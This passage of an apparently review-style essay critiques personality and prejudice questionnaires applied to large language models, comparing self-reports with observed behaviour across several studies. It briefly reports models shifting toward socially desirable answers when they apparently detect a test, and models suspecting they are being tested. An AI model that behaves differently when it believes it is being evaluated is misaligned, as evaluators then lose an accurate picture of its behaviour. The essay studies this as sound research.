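Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) carried out the most thorough favourable study, *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44, and 11 tests of related attributes, such as aggression and creativity. They needed scores that varied to calculate reliability, so they told each model to answer as the person described in a short biography, such as someone who likes to remodel homes. Each model answered every item 1,250 times, once for each combination of 50 biographies, five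 ways of introducing the statement and five ways of presenting the scale.

For models that had not been trained to follow instructions, the correlations between scores for the same trait on the two Big Five questionnaires were near zero. For the best models, Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, the average correlation was 0.90. Their Big Five scores were also related to their scores on the other tests much as people's are.

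These correlations describe how one model's answers vary between prompts. If a biography about loving parties raises the extraversion score on one questionnaire, it should raise it on the other too. Agreement between the scores shows that the model answers both questionnaires consistently, but not how it behaves without a biography. The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, accordingly limits its claim to some models "under specific prompting configurations".

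Serapio-García and colleagues also told models how strongly to show a trait, using nine levels from extremely low to extremely high. For 11 of the 12 models they tested, the requested levels had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80 with the questionnaire scores. The largest models then wrote social-media posts under the same instructions, and a program that predicts personality from text rated the posts. Its ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in an earlier study of people.

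The comparison with people is misleading because the same instruction shaped both the questionnaire answers and the posts. Suppose the requested level correlates at 0.90 with the questionnaire score and at 0.75 with the rating of the posts. The score and the rating will then correlate at about 0.68 (0.90 × 0.75), even if nothing else connects them. The result does show that large models can maintain a requested personality across two different tasks, which is useful to anyone designing a chatbot's personality.

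Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, also reached a favourable conclusion, but with a consumer survey instead of a personality test. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Llama 3 each completed the survey 500 times. They rated 13 statements about how useful and easy to use Amazon's product recommendations are and whether the respondent would keep buying from Amazon. The researchers compared the results with those of 248 human shoppers. All the models except Llama 2 met the usual standards for internal consistency, and GPT-4o's alphas were between 0.91 and 0.96.

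The method may have produced much of that consistency. Because repeated runs varied too little, the researchers filled in the first answer at random and kept every answer in the prompt as the model answered the rest. A model whose prompt contains "strongly agree" beside a statement that recommendations are enjoyable will probably also agree that they are interesting.

The paper's conclusion does not mention another difference between the models and people. Among the shoppers, ease of use was more strongly related to the intention to buy (a coefficient of 0.65) than usefulness was (0.22). In all four models, usefulness had the stronger relationship (for GPT-4o, 0.46 compared with 0.30 for ease of use). The researchers count this as agreement with people because every coefficient was positive and significant. The study is better evidence that models have learned which attitudes tend to go together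 than that they have any of those attitudes.

### Answers that depend on the form of the question

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, listed the answer options in reverse order for 17 models. A model that tends to pick the first option would then switch from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Most models changed many of their answers. Llama 3.1 8B kept only 28% of its answers on a racism scale, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19% on a sexism scale. Rewording the statements affected the answers less, and most models were about as consistent as 150 people who answered both wordings.

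Some models agree with almost any statement. *MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues, 2025) tested models with parts of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a clinical questionnaire of 567 true-or-false statements. Falcon-7B Instruct answered "true" 96% of the time. The inventory has a built-in check for this, so the team could exclude the model, but many shorter questionnaires have no such check.

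A milder tendency to agree can be harder to notice. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave the 44-item Big Five questionnaire to 25 models. The full extraversion scale had an alpha of 0.17, which Contreras attributes to agreement bias. The positively worded items alone had an alpha of 0.93, so leaving out the reverse-keyed items would have hidden the problem.

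Models also tend to describe themselves in flattering terms. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same questionnaire 20 times each. All three averaged about 4.3 for agreeableness and 2.0 for neuroticism, compared with 3.7 and 3.0 for people. The researchers take the small differences between runs as a sign of a stable personality, because scores vary far more between people. But one person's scores over 20 attempts would also vary less than the scores of different people.

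A high agreeableness score could be accurate, since developers train assistants to be patient and polite. However, Contreras cites work by Salecha and colleagues in which models' answers became up to 1.2 standard deviations more socially desirable as they saw more of a questionnaire, apparently because they detected that it was a test. Recent models also often write that they suspect they are being tested, so artificial scenarios may not show their ordinary behaviour either.

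The Big Five are useful for describing people partly because people's answers about related traits, such as talkativeness and sociability, rise and fall together. Several teams cited by Contreras and by Jung and colleagues looked for the same groupings in models' answers and didn't find them. GPT-4 did reproduce them when it answered as 2,000 invented people, so the result may depend on whether researchers assign the model a role. Without the groupings, it is unclear what a model's extraversion score measures.

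### From answers to behaviour

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's self-ratings and behaviour changed together. They gave 12 models questionnaires and five kinds of behavioural measure, including a card game about risk and a test of whether the model drops a moral judgement when a user disagrees. They varied the prompt and the temperature, then examined each model separately.

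About 24% of the links between self-rated traits and behaviour on the tasks were statistically significant. Chance would produce about 5%, so the self-ratings may have had some relation to behaviour. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the direction expected from research on people, close to the 50% that guessing would give. The largest Qwen model was the only one whose links matched the human direction clearly more often than chance, at 82%. Telling models to be agreeable sharply raised their self-rated agreeableness but hardly changed how readily they gave in to users.

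Instructions about personality had more effect in the study by Sakai and colleagues. The models played repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Setting a model's agreeableness to 1 or 5 changed its cooperation more than setting any other trait did. The two studies' results may differ partly because cooperation is close to the meaning of "agreeable", while giving in to a user's moral opinion is a less obvious consequence of being agreeable.

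The same researchers told each model its own measured scores before the game, and all three models cooperated more than when they weren't told. If the scores had described a disposition already guiding the model's choices, telling the model about them should have made little difference. But people might also play differently if reminded how agreeable they are, so this evidence is only suggestive.

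*Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) uses a questionnaire to check the personalities it assigns to simulated social-media users, but warns that passing doesn't guarantee that a personality will last through a long interaction.

### Twenty-five models and 300 new items

All these questionnaires use traits that psychologists defined for people, so human traits might be the wrong categories for models. Contreras tested this explanation by writing 300 items about things that models do. Of these, 240 are statements to rate, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for", and 60 are scenarios with four possible responses. The statements describe behaviour and avoid feelings. The 25 models came from 17 developers and included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered every item 30 times, in a new conversation each time.

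Contreras then looked for statements whose ratings rose and fell together, and kept 100 of the 240 in five groups:

- responsiveness: adapting to users and engaging with them
- deference: keeping to the request and withholding judgement
- guardedness: being cautious and refusing ambiguous requests
- boldness: giving original and confident opinions
- verbosity: adding disclaimers, preambles and offers that nobody asked for

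These scales are excellent by the usual internal checks. Their alphas range from 0.93 to 0.97, and separate analyses of the first and last 15 runs produced nearly the same five groups. But the models ranked quite differently on the scenarios, which targeted the same tendencies as the statements, and the average correlation between the two formats was −0.07. The two kinds of self-report were therefore inconsistent with each other even before Contreras compared them with behaviour.

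To observe behaviour, Contreras sent each model 20 everyday requests, five times each, producing 2,500 replies. On Prolific, 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies for all five tendencies, with a median of 37 ratings per model. Three judge models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each rated all 2,500 replies except those from its own developer's models. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

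| Tendency | Self-report and people | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People's ratings were noisy, with reliabilities between 0.31 and 0.62, so even perfect self-reports would have correlated with them at only about 0.55 to 0.78. The actual correlation averaged 0.09, far below that range. Guardedness is the clearest failure of self-report because people rated it most reliably and largely agreed with the model judges about it. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

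Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation is 0.40, or 0.71 after correction for unreliability, but the 95% interval for the uncorrected figure runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words in the replies. If the link is real, the self-reports may reflect the unrequested extras that readers notice rather than length.

One result points the other way, because models that described themselves as more guarded tended to use more refusal phrases (0.39, with an interval that just includes zero). Contreras disregards this measure because people rated models that used more of these phrases as less guarded. The word list may have counted phrases that weren't refusals. But this check assumes that the human ratings are right, so the finding is worth retesting with replies that someone has read and classified as refusals.

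The small number of models limits every result. For responsiveness, the interval for the correlation between self-reports and human ratings is −0.21 to 0.46, so a moderate relationship remains possible. The interval for the average correlation across all five tendencies is −0.07 to 0.18, which makes a moderate overall relationship unlikely. Contreras estimates that a study would need about 50 models to have an 80% chance of confirming a true correlation of 0.40.

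Models from one developer share data and training methods, so 25 models provide less information than 25 unrelated ones would. Leaving out OpenAI's four models changed the verbosity group substantially. The 20 requests, four per tendency, are a small sample of what people ask a chatbot to do, and may have given some tendencies little chance to show.

### When model judges agree with self-reports

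On responsiveness, self-reports matched the model judges' ratings much better than people's ratings (0.53 against 0.18). A researcher who had used only model judges would have concluded that the questionnaire worked. Part of the gap comes from noise in the human ratings, since people rated far fewer replies than the judges did, but correcting the human figure for unreliability raises it only to 0.26.

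The judges may share something with the self-reports that people's ratings lack. Suppose instead that a single quality explained all the agreement, and that self-reports, judges and people correlated with it at a, b and c. The three pairs would then correlate at ab, bc and ac. Because b can't exceed 1, ac must be at least ab × bc, so

r(self-report, people) ≥ r(self-report, judges) × r(people, judges) = 0.53 × 0.59 ≈ 0.31

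The actual figure is 0.18. With 25 models, this shortfall could be due to chance. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 is only just significant (p = 0.04), and this was one of many comparisons. The other four tendencies show no clear link between self-reports and judges' ratings.

If the effect is real, one possible cause is that the judges and the tested models have learned similar concepts of a good assistant. Controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks left their agreement intact, so it doesn't seem to come from a shared bias toward long or heavily formatted replies. Adding judges wouldn't remove a bias they all share, so researchers would need people to rate at least some of the same replies.

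### Sexism, racism and moral advice

A mistaken score matters more when the questionnaire is about prejudice. Jung and colleagues compared established tests of sexism, racism and morality with three realistic tasks, in which models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users moving to a new city, and gave advice on moral dilemmas.

Scores on the tests correlated with one another as theory predicts. Models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores (correlation 0.47), as people do. A general reluctance to endorse offensive statements could produce this pattern, because it would lower both scores.

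The scores didn't identify the models that behaved worst. For sexism and racism, test scores correlated negatively with bias in the task, so models that looked less prejudiced on the test tended to show more bias in the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but wrote letters that praised women for being warm and generous, language that can count against female candidates for management. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers safety training that an ordinary request for a letter does not.

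The behavioural comparison covered only 16 models and one task per test. With so few models, a correlation has to reach about 0.50 to be statistically significant, so some of the negative results could be chance. Word choice in reference letters is only one sign of sexism, and a model might do better or worse when ranking job applicants. Still, a company that approved a model for hiring because of a low test score would have no good evidence that the model's letters were fair.

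### Test items written by models or taken from real requests

Researchers can also have models write the test items. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) popularised this approach. A model can quickly write thousands of statements, which makes it practical to test for many tendencies that no existing questionnaire covers. But each statement then has only a design label, which records the tendency it was written to express.

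Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) show how unreliable such labels can be in *Value Portrait*. They asked GPT-4o to write replies, each meant to express a particular value, such as tradition or achievement. When they compared people's reactions to these replies with those people's own values, only 11.25% of the replies matched the intended value.

The team therefore let people's answers determine what each item measured. They took 104 real questions from chatbot users, Reddit and an advice column and had GPT-4o write five varied replies to each. About 46 people per reply rated how similar it was to their own thoughts and completed a values questionnaire and the BFI-10. If people who cared more about tradition tended to identify with a reply, it became a tradition item.

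Some of the resulting labels are probably due to chance. The team calculated 7,800 correlations (each of 520 replies against ten values and five traits) and kept the 836 that were significant and larger than 0.3 in either direction. With 46 people, an unrelated pair passes that test about 4% of the time, so about 330 would have passed even if none of the pairs were related. A second group of participants could show for which items the correlations replicate.

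The 44 tested models then rated how similar each reply was to their "own thoughts". They tended to give higher ratings to replies linked to benevolence and security than to those linked to power. The questions come from real use, but the models are still rating themselves, and an item that reveals a person's values may not reveal a model's. A more direct test would have the model answer the user's question and have people judge which values its answer reflects.
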